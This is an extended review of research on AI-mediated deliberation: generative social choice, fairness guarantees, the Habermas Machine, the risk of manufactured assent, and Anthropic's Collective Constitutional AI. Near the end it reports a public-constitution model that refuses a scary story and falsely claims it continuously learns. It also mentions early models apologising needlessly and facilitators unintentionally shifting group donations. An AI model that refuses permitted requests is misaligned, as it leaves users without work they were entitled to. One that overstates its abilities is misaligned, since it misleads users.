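A single statement has to merge opposing views or leave some out, but a set of statements can include them all. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues develop a way to choose such a set. They prove that their procedure is fair if a model can do two things perfectly: write the statement that would best satisfy part of a group, and predict how much any person would like a given statement. They then test how well a real model does both.

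Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people assigned to each. The system looks for a statement that 20 people would like very much, assigns it to the 20 who like it best, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. This guarantees that no group of 20 people would all rate the same omitted statement "good" or better while all rating their assigned statements below "good". The same holds for every other level of the scale.

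In a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents, 84 felt that the five statements represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is better evidence than a model's score, because the participants gave the ratings themselves. But a person can feel well represented by one statement out of five and reject the other four, so the high ratings don't show that the 84 people agreed about abortion.

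*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines a simpler alternative to AI drafting, in which an algorithm selects some of the participants' own opinions. This avoids rewriting what people said, but someone still has to decide whom to quote. Under the basic standard, justified representation, two very popular opinions in a set of seven might satisfy the rule, and the other five could then be any of the participants' opinions. That is why it is important to require each statement to represent the same number of people.

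Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, also apply proportionality to the length of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so their rule reserves nine-tenths of the words for the larger side. They also prove how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. For instance, if its statements win only four-fifths of the support that the best possible ones would, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to be protected. Nobody knows how large the model's mistakes are in a real case, so the group size needed for protection is also unknown.

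Their system did better than four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and one set of residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky. A language model gave the scores, not the reviewers or residents. On the reviews of an obesity drug, a model given the topic but no reviews scored 3.15 on a six-point scale, against 3.39 for the full system. This difference could be due to chance. A text can evidently match people's opinions quite well without drawing on anything they said.

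### The core in a group split six to four

In early 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described generative social choice as the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. Later proposals aim to give similar guarantees to groups that need a single text, using a concept from cooperative game theory called the core. An outcome is in the core if no subgroup could do better for its members by using its proportional share of the influence separately.

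*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies this to lotteries over possible texts. Suppose the ten residents are considering two texts, A, a proposal to close the high street every Saturday, and B, a proposal to keep it open. The six who want the closure value A at 1 and B at 0, and the four shopkeepers value A at 0 and B at 1.

Under majority voting, A always wins and the shopkeepers get 0. With four-tenths of the influence, they could have secured B four times in ten, which is worth 0.4 to each of them. Majority voting is therefore outside the core. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B is in the core, because it gives each side what it could secure alone. A coin toss is outside the core, because the six would expect 0.5 when they could secure 0.6.

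Suppose a model drafts text C, which closes the street from ten to four and lets shops take deliveries earlier. If all ten residents value C at 0.7, everyone prefers it to the lottery. The lottery is then no longer in the core, but always choosing C is. If they valued C at only 0.5, the six could do better with their own share, so C would not be in the core. A compromise has to be good enough to win over the larger side, and a model that can write many drafts may help a group find one.

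Blair and Larson find a lottery in the core by maximising the product of the members' expected values, the same kind of product that Bakker and colleagues' formula uses when α is 1. With only A and B available, the product is q⁶ × (1 − q)⁴, where q is the chance of picking A, and it is largest when q is 0.6. Nobody can list every possible text, so the guarantee applies only to the texts the system considers. Blair and Larson checked it on an artificial example with 81 texts. The guarantee also covers the lottery but not its result. If the draw produces A, the shopkeepers had a fair chance but still end up with a text that gives them nothing.

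*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes a version for single statements, the proportional veto core. A subgroup with 40 per cent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60 per cent of the possible drafts to it. Suppose ten drafts range from 1, which never closes the street, to 10, which closes it every Saturday. The six prefer higher numbers and the four prefer lower ones. The six can block drafts 1 to 5, because they prefer at least five other drafts to each of these. The four can block drafts 8 to 10, because they prefer at least seven others to each. Drafts 6 and 7 survive, so the result favours the majority without giving it its first choice. Under the Schulze method, draft 10 would win, since six people prefer it to every other draft.

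This protects every possible subgroup, whereas group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the rates of agreement in different opinion groups, protects only groups that someone has identified beforehand. But the protection depends on which drafts the model writes. If seven of the ten drafts were slight variations on full closure, drafts 6 and 7 would both be among them, and the four could not block them. The proposal's designers acknowledge that the members must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. Also, only the ten people in the discussion have shares of influence. Drivers from the next town have none, although discourse ethics would require a hearing for everyone affected.

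### Choosing each word for the least satisfied member

When a group needs a single text rather than a lottery, Blair and Larson give up the guarantee and try to make the text as good as possible for whoever likes it least. They do this while the model is writing, one word or part of a word at a time. They give the model each participant's opinion in turn and measure how likely it would be to continue the text in each possible way if it were writing for that person alone. At each step, their best-performing search scores each unfinished text by how well it suits the participant it suits least, then keeps the four with the highest scores.

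The method requires the probabilities to respond to the words that matter to a person. To check this, Blair and Larson told a model that someone favoured stricter gun laws and compared two sentences that differed only in whether background checks should be "more" or "less" strict. The probabilities changed mostly at that word.

For their main results, Blair and Larson took three questions from the 2024 study and measured how surprising each statement was to the model when it wrote for the participant the statement suited least. Lower scores are better. The word-by-word search averaged 2.9, compared with 9.7 for a version of the Habermas Machine that used the same small model and 15.7 for the original machine's statements. The search was likely to score best because it chose its words to lower this score. The original statements also came from a different model, whose style may have raised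 their scores.

A further test on five other questions gave mixed results. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, ranked the statements from six methods on each participant's behalf, and the researchers recorded the worst rank each statement received. The method that did best was a simple one that writes 50 complete drafts and keeps the one that scores best for the least satisfied participant. Its worst rank averaged 3.3 out of 6, compared with 5.1 for the word-by-word search and 5.4 for the Habermas Machine procedure. The model's probabilities are also only a rough guide to what people think. Blair and Larson compared them with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a correlation they call somewhat low.

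Blair and Larson did not ask people to rate any of the newly generated statements. They recommend that groups discuss such texts rather than treat them as binding decisions. Discussion would also let participants say whether the text had reported their views correctly.

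## Why people assent to AI-drafted statements

People may endorse a group statement because it reads well or because they trust the machine that wrote it, even when it reports their views accurately and gives each side its share. AI mediation is therefore open to the charge that it manufactures assent: that the wording, the source or the design of the process produces the agreement, and the reasons for the statement contribute little. If Wellmer is right that a consensus is worth no more than the reasons behind it, such an agreement would be worth very little.

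The argument has four steps:

1. The system selects the draft that it predicts the members will rank highest.
2. Some features of a text raise endorsement without giving anyone a better reason to accept what it proposes. Length, fluency, vagueness and apparent neutrality are likely candidates.
3. Selecting for endorsement therefore tends to favour texts with these features, even if nobody intends it.
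4. So a high rate of endorsement does not by itself show that people accepted a statement for good reasons.

The conclusion is weaker than the charge that a system manufactured people's assent, because it leaves open that they had good reasons. A critic who makes that charge must show that presentation produced a large part of the assent. The first step of the argument describes how the Habermas Machine works, but the second and third need evidence.

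The third step also depends on how the drafts differ. Suppose a draft's appeal to a group is the sum of two unrelated scores, one for its proposal and one for its presentation, and that both follow a bell curve. If the two scores vary equally among the sixteen drafts, presentation accounts for half of the winner's average lead over a typical draft. If the proposal scores vary twice as widely, presentation accounts for a fifth. The second case seems closer to the truth, because one model writes all sixteen drafts in much the same style. However, fine-tuning on highly rated statements may have made all sixteen more polished, and an election among them cannot reveal an advantage they share.

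### Length, polish and vagueness

The effect of length is the best documented. A statement's length affected participants' answers even when Tessler and colleagues asked them, "do you personally agree with this statement?" Part of a longer statement's appeal may be legitimate, because it has room for more arguments and more of the members' concerns, though length alone is no reason to agree. Length also doesn't fully explain the machine's lead over lay mediators, which remained after controlling for length.

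Polish is harder to judge because a clear statement helps readers see what the group is proposing and raise good objections to it. Fluency does harm when it makes a weak argument seem strong. Content clearly matters too. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafts, those members agreed with the drafts less, even though they rated their quality about as highly. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining agreement came from polish.

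The larger the group, the stronger the incentive to write a vague statement. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a specific claim, and they judge independently, all the members of a group of five will accept it 59 per cent of the time. All the members of a group of 100 will accept it about three times in 100,000, so a statement is much more likely to win everyone's assent if it leaves the claim out. Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for large groups may be bland, although they found those for small groups informative.

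People can have good reasons for accepting a bland statement. Nearly everyone in the voting-age group could sincerely agree that young people's involvement in politics matters, but that agreement would not help anyone decide who should vote. A vague phrase can also hide a disagreement about policy. If the statement calls for a trial "with better civic education", two members may both endorse it even though one thinks the education has to come first and the other expects both to start together.

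### Cohen and Kugelberg on apparent objectivity

In May 2025, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg published a letter in *Science* about the 2024 study. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggest that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. They call for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes two of their supporting points, that different voting rules can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs, and that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects as most representative.

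The technical points are correct, although the choice of rule made little difference in the real groups that Bakker and colleagues studied. Human mediators also make choices that affect the result, but people know that a human mediator has opinions and can watch for their influence. A participant who believes the machine merely adds up the group's views has less reason to be wary.

This psychological hypothesis holds only if participants believed that the system was objective and that belief raised their endorsement. Outside raters found the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but that may be an accurate description of the texts. All the participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. None of the seven experiments varied what the researchers told people about the source, so the results cannot show what difference that knowledge made.

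Tessler and colleagues (2026) worry about the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm's output even when it is better than a human's. They recommend explaining how the system works and emphasising that it follows principles such as fairness, but emphasising fairness could raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. They also propose showing participants the system's predictions about them. This is a better remedy for both problems, because people can then base their trust on how accurate the predictions are.

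### How people react to the label "AI"

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found that telling people an AI would run part of a discussion made the discussion less attractive to them. This suggests that people don't generally regard AI as objective, since that view should make AI involvement more attractive. The study surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, in a sample matched to the adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three tasks attributed at random to an AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the likely quality of the process, including whether they trusted it.

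Attributing a task to AI lowered respondents' interest by 0.30 points and their quality ratings by 0.29. Both effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Respondents were especially hesitant about letting AI summarise content, structure arguments and aggregate opinions, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but they rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

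The survey is evidence against the idea that the general public trusts AI mediators too much, but it didn't measure how people react to an actual statement, because respondents only imagined a session. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that their result conflicts with the warmer reactions in the 2024 study, and suggest that people may become more supportive once they have experienced such a system.

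The conflict may also come from who takes part, because the label's effect varied with people's attitudes to AI. The loss of interest shrank by 0.13 for each point that a respondent rated the risks of AI below the average, so someone two points below the average would lose almost none. People who saw large benefits in AI also lost little or no interest. These are the people most likely to volunteer for an AI-mediated discussion. The participants could therefore trust the machine too readily, as Cohen and Kugelberg suspect, while most of the public trusts it less than it trusts human organisers. If so, high endorsement among volunteers would be a poor guide to how everyone else would react to the same text.

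### Liking a process that changes the result

Another experiment shows that people can prefer an AI-assisted process for benefits that are hard to find in the record. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed by text, in groups of three, how to divide donations among charities, and their decisions determined how the researchers paid out $7,200. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one without AI, one with an AI that summarised the conversation, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as members agreeing without giving reasons.

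Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median agreement score after discussion was already 100 out of 100. Participants still preferred the facilitated discussions, and many said this was because the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. The transcripts show no consistent improvement in how evenly members shared turns, and the people in a group sent 14 messages per discussion instead of 15.

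Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, because the number of turns people take is a poor measure of their influence. A facilitator can give a quiet member's suggestion more weight by repeating it, even if she writes nothing more. But the comparison does show that feeling heard is different from getting an equal share of the conversation, so a survey of whether people felt heard cannot replace a measurement of how much each person contributed.

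The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the more active facilitator than on their own, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent, and perhaps more respectable, by restating splits that members had proposed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances of finding a spurious shift. But if the facilitators had no effect, shifts this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A summary can evidently influence a decision unintentionally, even when it contains only what members have said.

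The near-perfect agreement is itself a reason for caution. The researchers gave groups that agreed more closely a greater say in the final payout, and checked that participants understood this. So a member who favoured a different split had good reason to adopt the others' figures, even if she had not changed her mind about the charities. That incentive probably explains part of the agreement, whether or not an AI was involved.

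### Whether AI help changes opinions

AI writing help can improve a political conversation without changing anyone's policy positions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) studied divisive online political conversations in which they gave one person an AI assistant. It suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views, though neither changed their policy positions.

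This makes it harder to argue that smooth, considerate wording alone wins people over. But the assistant was helping one person address another and had no position of its own to promote, whereas with a group statement, everyone is asked to accept a position. In *DeliberationBench*, by contrast, models that discussed policy questions directly with people changed many of those people's views. The kind of help an AI gives seems to matter a good deal, so results from one kind may not carry over to another.

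An AI that only asks questions falls somewhere between the two. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested one on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a neutral introduction to one of three disputed policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All three members of a group did the same exercise, then discussed the policy with each other by text.

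During the preparation, 30 per cent of the people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, ratings had moved by similar amounts in all three conditions (an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups, 0.76 in the writing groups and 0.79 in the video groups), and the direction of movement did not differ. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway. This eases the worry that a chatbot would steer people's opinions, at least for a model instructed to stay neutral and for the three policies in the experiment.

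### Measuring the discussion itself

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in how people argued. They scored each relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme based on Habermas's discourse ethics. It measures, among other things, how fully people justify their demands, whether they treat counterarguments with respect and whether they try to build agreement. A message consisting only of "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, a participant conceded that live facial recognition had advantages, but argued that searches made with a warrant after a crime would serve the same purpose without constant surveillance.

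Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group; 50 per cent would mean no difference. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had written alone. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

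The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it reached 0.38. Perhaps people who already agree have little need to explain themselves. If so, a system that seeks agreement early might remove the disagreement that prompts people to give reasons.

A critique in Communications of the ACM faults the 2024 study for measuring agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another. Li and colleagues did ask about some of this. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported somewhat more empathy for opponents (0.15 standard deviations) and a better understanding of their reasons (0.17) than people who had written alone. After the discussion, the difference in empathy remained, but the chatbot groups no longer had a clear lead in understanding.

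A weakness of the scoring is that the same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and judged the messages. If the chatbot encouraged people to argue in a style that the model favours, the scores may reflect that style. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement. This makes a large error less likely, but a larger check by people who did not know which exercise each group had done would be more convincing.

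The index also measures whether people offer reasons, not whether the reasons are good, so a message can score well for justification while resting on a false claim. Even so, the experiment comes closer than any endorsement rating to measuring what matters in discourse ethics. Researchers could apply parts of the index to the opinions and critiques people write for the Habermas Machine, but not the parts about answering one another, because its users never do.

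### What an endorser may mean

Suppose the voting-age group receives this statement: "Most of us would support a trial in local elections, though one of us thinks sixteen is too young to vote." All five mark "agree". They may mean at least three different things:

| Meaning | What the endorsement supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "I agree with the proposal" | She thinks a trial is right | Her reasons may be poor, or the wording may have swayed her |
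| "This is a fair summary" | The text reports the group accurately | She may think a trial is wrong |
| "I can live with this" | She is unlikely to resist a trial | She may prefer something else, or may just want to finish |

Tessler and colleagues use these differences to defend the system against the complaint that agreement is not always desirable. They argue that a group statement need not express a single view, and that endorsing it may only mark a "settled disagreement". Their 2026 account develops this idea using a sense of common ground borrowed from linguistics: what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. Common ground can be a list of the group's agreements and disagreements, to guide a later vote. It can also be a "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, though they don't fully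 agree with its content.

The defence works well for statements that report a disagreement. The one opponent of votes at sixteen can honestly say that she personally agrees with the text above, because it describes her position correctly. The defence works less well for a statement such as "We believe that the government should hold a trial." She should not say she personally agrees with that, however fair the process was. If she does, the rating overstates support for the trial.

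Accepting the defence also changes what the ratings are evidence of. Endorsing a text as a fair summary is not evidence that its proposal is right, even if five people do it. Someone who endorses the text because the process was fair is relying on her beliefs about the process. Cohen and Kugelberg's worry is then more serious, because misunderstanding how the machine chose the text would undermine her whole reason for accepting it.

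Researchers could reduce the confusion with little effort by asking about each meaning of "agree" separately. They would ask each member whether she thinks the proposal is right, whether the text represents the group's views fairly, and whether she would accept it as a basis for action. If five members call the text fair and two support the proposal, the statement is a useful account of their disagreement, but a single "agree" button could make it look like a consensus.

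### Separating reasons from presentation

The simplest way to test whether trust in the source explains assent is to vary the label. Researchers could collect statements by the machine and by human mediators, match them for length, and show each to some members with its true source and to others with no source. If members still preferred the machine's statements without knowing who wrote them, trust in AI could not explain the preference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 of a standard deviation, like the loss of interest in the German survey, researchers would need about 700 people in each condition, and more if members of a group respond alike.

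A further comparison could test Cohen and Kugelberg's hypothesis. After people endorsed a winning statement, researchers could show them all the statement that another voting rule would have chosen. Half would be told where it came from and why the rules differ, and the other half would be told only that it was another draft. If endorsement of the winner fell further in the first group, some of the original endorsement had depended on the belief that the machine had found the one correct summary.

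Comparing equally polished statements for rival proposals would test whether the wording affects assent. The same model could write one statement for a local trial and another for keeping the voting age at 18 in every election, and outside raters could confirm that the two were equally clear and well written. If 80 per cent of members agreed with the first and, on a separate occasion, 75 per cent agreed with the second, at least 55 per cent would have agreed with two incompatible proposals. Some of them might be able to live with either policy, which is another reason to ask about that separately, but the rest would have been responding to something other than the proposal.

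Researchers could poll participants again a month later to see what remains of their agreement once the text is out of sight. They could ask for each person's position in plain wording not taken from the statement, then ask for their main reason and the best objection to it. A person who still holds the view and can answer the objection has probably absorbed an argument. Persistence alone is weaker evidence, because people can hold on to a slogan for years and can forget the good reasons that once persuaded them.

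Researchers could also test whether people notice a bad reason, which none of these tests would reveal. They would give some groups a sound statement and others an equally polished version with a false claim or an argument that doesn't support its conclusion, then correct the flaw before anyone left. If 80 per cent endorsed the sound version and 20 per cent the flawed one, each endorsement would quadruple the odds that a statement was sound. If 70 per cent endorsed the flawed version instead, each endorsement would raise the odds by only about 14 per cent, and even unanimous approval by five independent readers would not quite double them.

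## Public input on the principles of AI models

Members of a Habermas Machine group can read the winning statement and say whether they endorse it, but participants in the two best-known projects that asked the public how AI models should behave never judged the final wording. They voted on separate rules or ranked sample answers. Staff then decided how to turn those responses into principles, so what the participants agreed to depends on who made those decisions.

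The earlier project used Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. For each prompt, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. Its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), considered public input crucial because AI would shape how people work and communicate. Written principles offered a direct way to turn that input into model behaviour.

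### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants proposed rules and voted on them through Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. Polis users can vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements and can add their own, but they can't reply to one another. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a longer account with the same title, describe how the votes became a constitution:

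| Step | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | The researchers, with a survey company | 1,002 US adults |
| Writing examples to start the voting | The researchers | 21 seed statements |
| Proposing rules and voting | The participants | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes |
| Removing or rewording unsuitable statements | CIP | 275 statements |
| Grouping participants by their votes | A standard Polis algorithm | Two opinion groups |
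| Setting the cut-off for consensus | The researchers | The top statements, up to 95 ideas |
| Merging and rewording | The researchers | 75 principles |
| Training and adjusting the model | Anthropic | One "Public" model |

The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Race was not a criterion, because the survey company's tools did not cover it. To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people had sent in confused or meaningless text. The filter probably excluded many people who took little interest in chatbots but whom chatbots could still affect, for instance when an employer or public office used one. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by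 March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read and talked about such systems.

The researchers wrote the 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have affected the results much, because 275 statements remained after moderation. However, wording from nine of the seeds appears in the final 75 principles, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. One of the nine is the principle against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants would probably have proposed some of these rules anyway, and they could vote against any of them, but roughly one principle in eight began with the researchers.

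CIP removed about three-quarters of the statements, following criteria that the partners had set in advance. Many were duplicates, nonsense or abuse. CIP also removed requests that training on a constitution could not satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", since the model had no means of reporting anything. It also removed one participant's proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. The technical grounds were mostly sound, but they meant that participants could influence only how the chatbot answered, not who could use it or what the company did with it.

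Huang and colleagues counted an average of 34 votes per person, enough to cover about an eighth of the 275 statements. Most participants therefore never saw most of the rules that went into the constitution.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis finds opinion groups by placing participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and dividing the map into clusters. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. These add up to more than 1,002 because they include participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid.

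The researchers then gave each statement s a score for group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each P is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of that group would vote "agree" on the statement. The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. If the algorithm had found a third group, the formula would have had a third factor.

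Every group has the same influence on the score, whatever its size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to group A and 100 to group B. If 95 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B support a rule, it has 905 supporters but scores only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. A rule with 85 per cent support in each group has 850 supporters and scores 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The second rule scores much higher, despite having fewer supporters, because the two groups support it equally.

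A statement reached the cut-off of 0.723 if just over 85 per cent of each group agreed with it, or if everyone in one group and 72 per cent of the other did. A statement could therefore count as "consensus" in this project even if nearly 15 per cent of each group voted "disagree" or "pass", which would be about 150 of the 1,002 participants if everyone had voted.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, since a statement with 51 per cent support in each group would have scored only 0.26. But the objection has some merit when the dissenters don't form a group on the map. If the 15 per cent who oppose a rule are spread evenly across both groups, the formula gives them no special protection. People with a particular disability or religion could easily be spread out in this way.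 The researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether any such minority had consistently lost.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which set the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted to compare models trained on similar lists, and worried that a much longer list might disrupt the training. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but they made the standard for consensus depend on the length of a document written by Anthropic's staff, rather than on a judgement about how much agreement is enough. The median statement scored 0.70, equivalent to about 84 per cent support in each group, and just missed the cut-off. It might have been included if Anthropic's list had been a little longer.

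The scores were also less precise than the three decimal places to which they were reported. The 275 statements received about 139 votes each on average. If the votes were spread evenly, about 90 came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. The score of a statement near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of roughly ±0.1. With a different sample of voters, many statements just above the cut-off could have changed places with those just below it.

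### How staff merged and reworded the rules

Three people independently merged statements that expressed similar ideas, then settled their differences by discussion. This kept an idea from gaining extra weight in training just because several participants had proposed it. But Anthropic was unsure about merging the statements, because keeping the repetitions would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion.

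Merging statements could also add content that participants had not voted on. They had voted on three statements: that the AI should not say racist or sexist things, should not encourage racism, and should not discriminate on race or sexual preference. The merged principle favours the response that "least encourages racism or sexism", among other things, although none of the three statements mentioned encouraging sexism. Hardly anyone would object to this addition, but a similar change on a more disputed subject could matter a good deal.

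The researchers then rewrote each rule as an instruction to choose between responses, which made absolute rules comparative. One statement said that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident that the information was valid. Under the resulting principle, the grader chooses the response "least likely" to do this, so it still has to reward one response even if both are guesses. Constitutional AI works by comparing responses, so some such change was unavoidable. Anthropic considered putting each statement, word for word, into a fixed template, but that would have departed from the style of the constitution it already knew worked.

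Participants also never said which rules should take priority. The final list favours the least scary and least toxic responses, but also those most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter". These principles conflict if a user asks for a crude joke. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and say that resolving them in practice will need much more human input.

Most of the 75 principles can be traced to statements that many participants supported, but nobody voted on the list as a whole. If each participant had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with each principle, independently of the others, the chance of agreeing with all 75 would be 0.9⁷⁵, or about one in 2,700, and the most likely number of people in the sample who agreed with everything would be zero. Real opinions are not independent, which would raise the number, and a person can reasonably support a constitution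 while disliking a few lines of it. The researchers could have measured support for the whole list by sending it back to the same people for a final vote.

### What the public constitution included and omitted

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

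Some statements failed because they had little support in either group, including "AI should be an ordained minister", "AI should have emotion" and a demand not to train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues list these as conflicting public statements, but the researchers wrote both as seed statements. The votes still showed a real division, though over a question that the public had not raised in this form. Without either rule, the model had no guidance on one of the most important political choices that participants considered.

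Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. No principle on the public list mentions them, even though one seed statement asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. An all-American sample may have had less reason to care about this than people elsewhere, who might also use the model but had no vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't represent everyone such models affect.

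Several principles that passed are extremely vague, which helps explain why few people objected to them. They favour the response with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". A grader model that has to choose the response with the most good qualities must apply a standard of good that comes from its earlier training, not from the participants.

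Huang and colleagues hope that the general level of agreement means public participation could cross partisan lines. They scored how polarising each statement was as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if, for example, 80 per cent agreed and 5 per cent disagreed. This is low for an American survey that touched on free speech and discrimination. The abstract wording probably explains some of the agreement, and the researchers accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

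### The model trained on the public's list

Anthropic trained two small models, Public and Standard, that differed only in their constitutions. The Standard model used the company's own list. The models performed almost identically on tests of ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the Public model scored 72.3 per cent and the Standard model 72.4 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively.

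The Public model showed less social bias on BBQ, a test that includes questions without enough information to answer. If a question mentions a young person and an old one and asks which of them is forgetful, a model that picks the old one is relying on a stereotype. The Public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, and it improved most on disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principles on accessibility may explain the improvement for disability. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model without those principles. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small.

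Human raters also talked to both models, chose the responses they preferred, and found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the Standard model led by 22 Elo points, meaning it would win about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this lead as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. Either way, the public constitution seems to have reduced safety little, if at all, by this measure.

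Another test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The Public model's answers matched every political group's slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give a political opinion. The Americans who chose its principles had emphasized impartiality, and people can want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves.

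None of these tests measured whether the Public model followed its constitution. Some of its answers suggest that it did, with results the voters may not have wanted. Asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one, but the Public model refused, apparently because of the principle favouring the least scary response. Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", in line with a principle about learning from mistakes. The Standard model correctly replied that it did not learn from new experiences. People who voted for the principle about learning from mistakes probably did not want the model to claim an ability it lacked.

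Huang and colleagues recommend showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can see what an abstract principle might lead to. They also suggest letting participants deliberate with one another.

Anthropic's engineers made other choices that affected the models. Early versions of both models overemphasized harmlessness and answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and found that the weighting had a far larger effect than they had expected. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. A principle can have little effect on a model if it seldom applies during training.

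### OpenAI's early experiments

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each, under the name Democratic Inputs to AI, for outside experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The grants did not commit OpenAI to adopting any rules the experiments produced. In January 2024 the company said it would set up a team to build on the work.

OpenAI also worked with CIP on "alignment assemblies". According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, members of the US public said which AI risks worried them most in a June 2023 pilot. The resulting list was meant to inform model testing and release decisions. Participants helped decide which risks to examine but did not set rules for the models.

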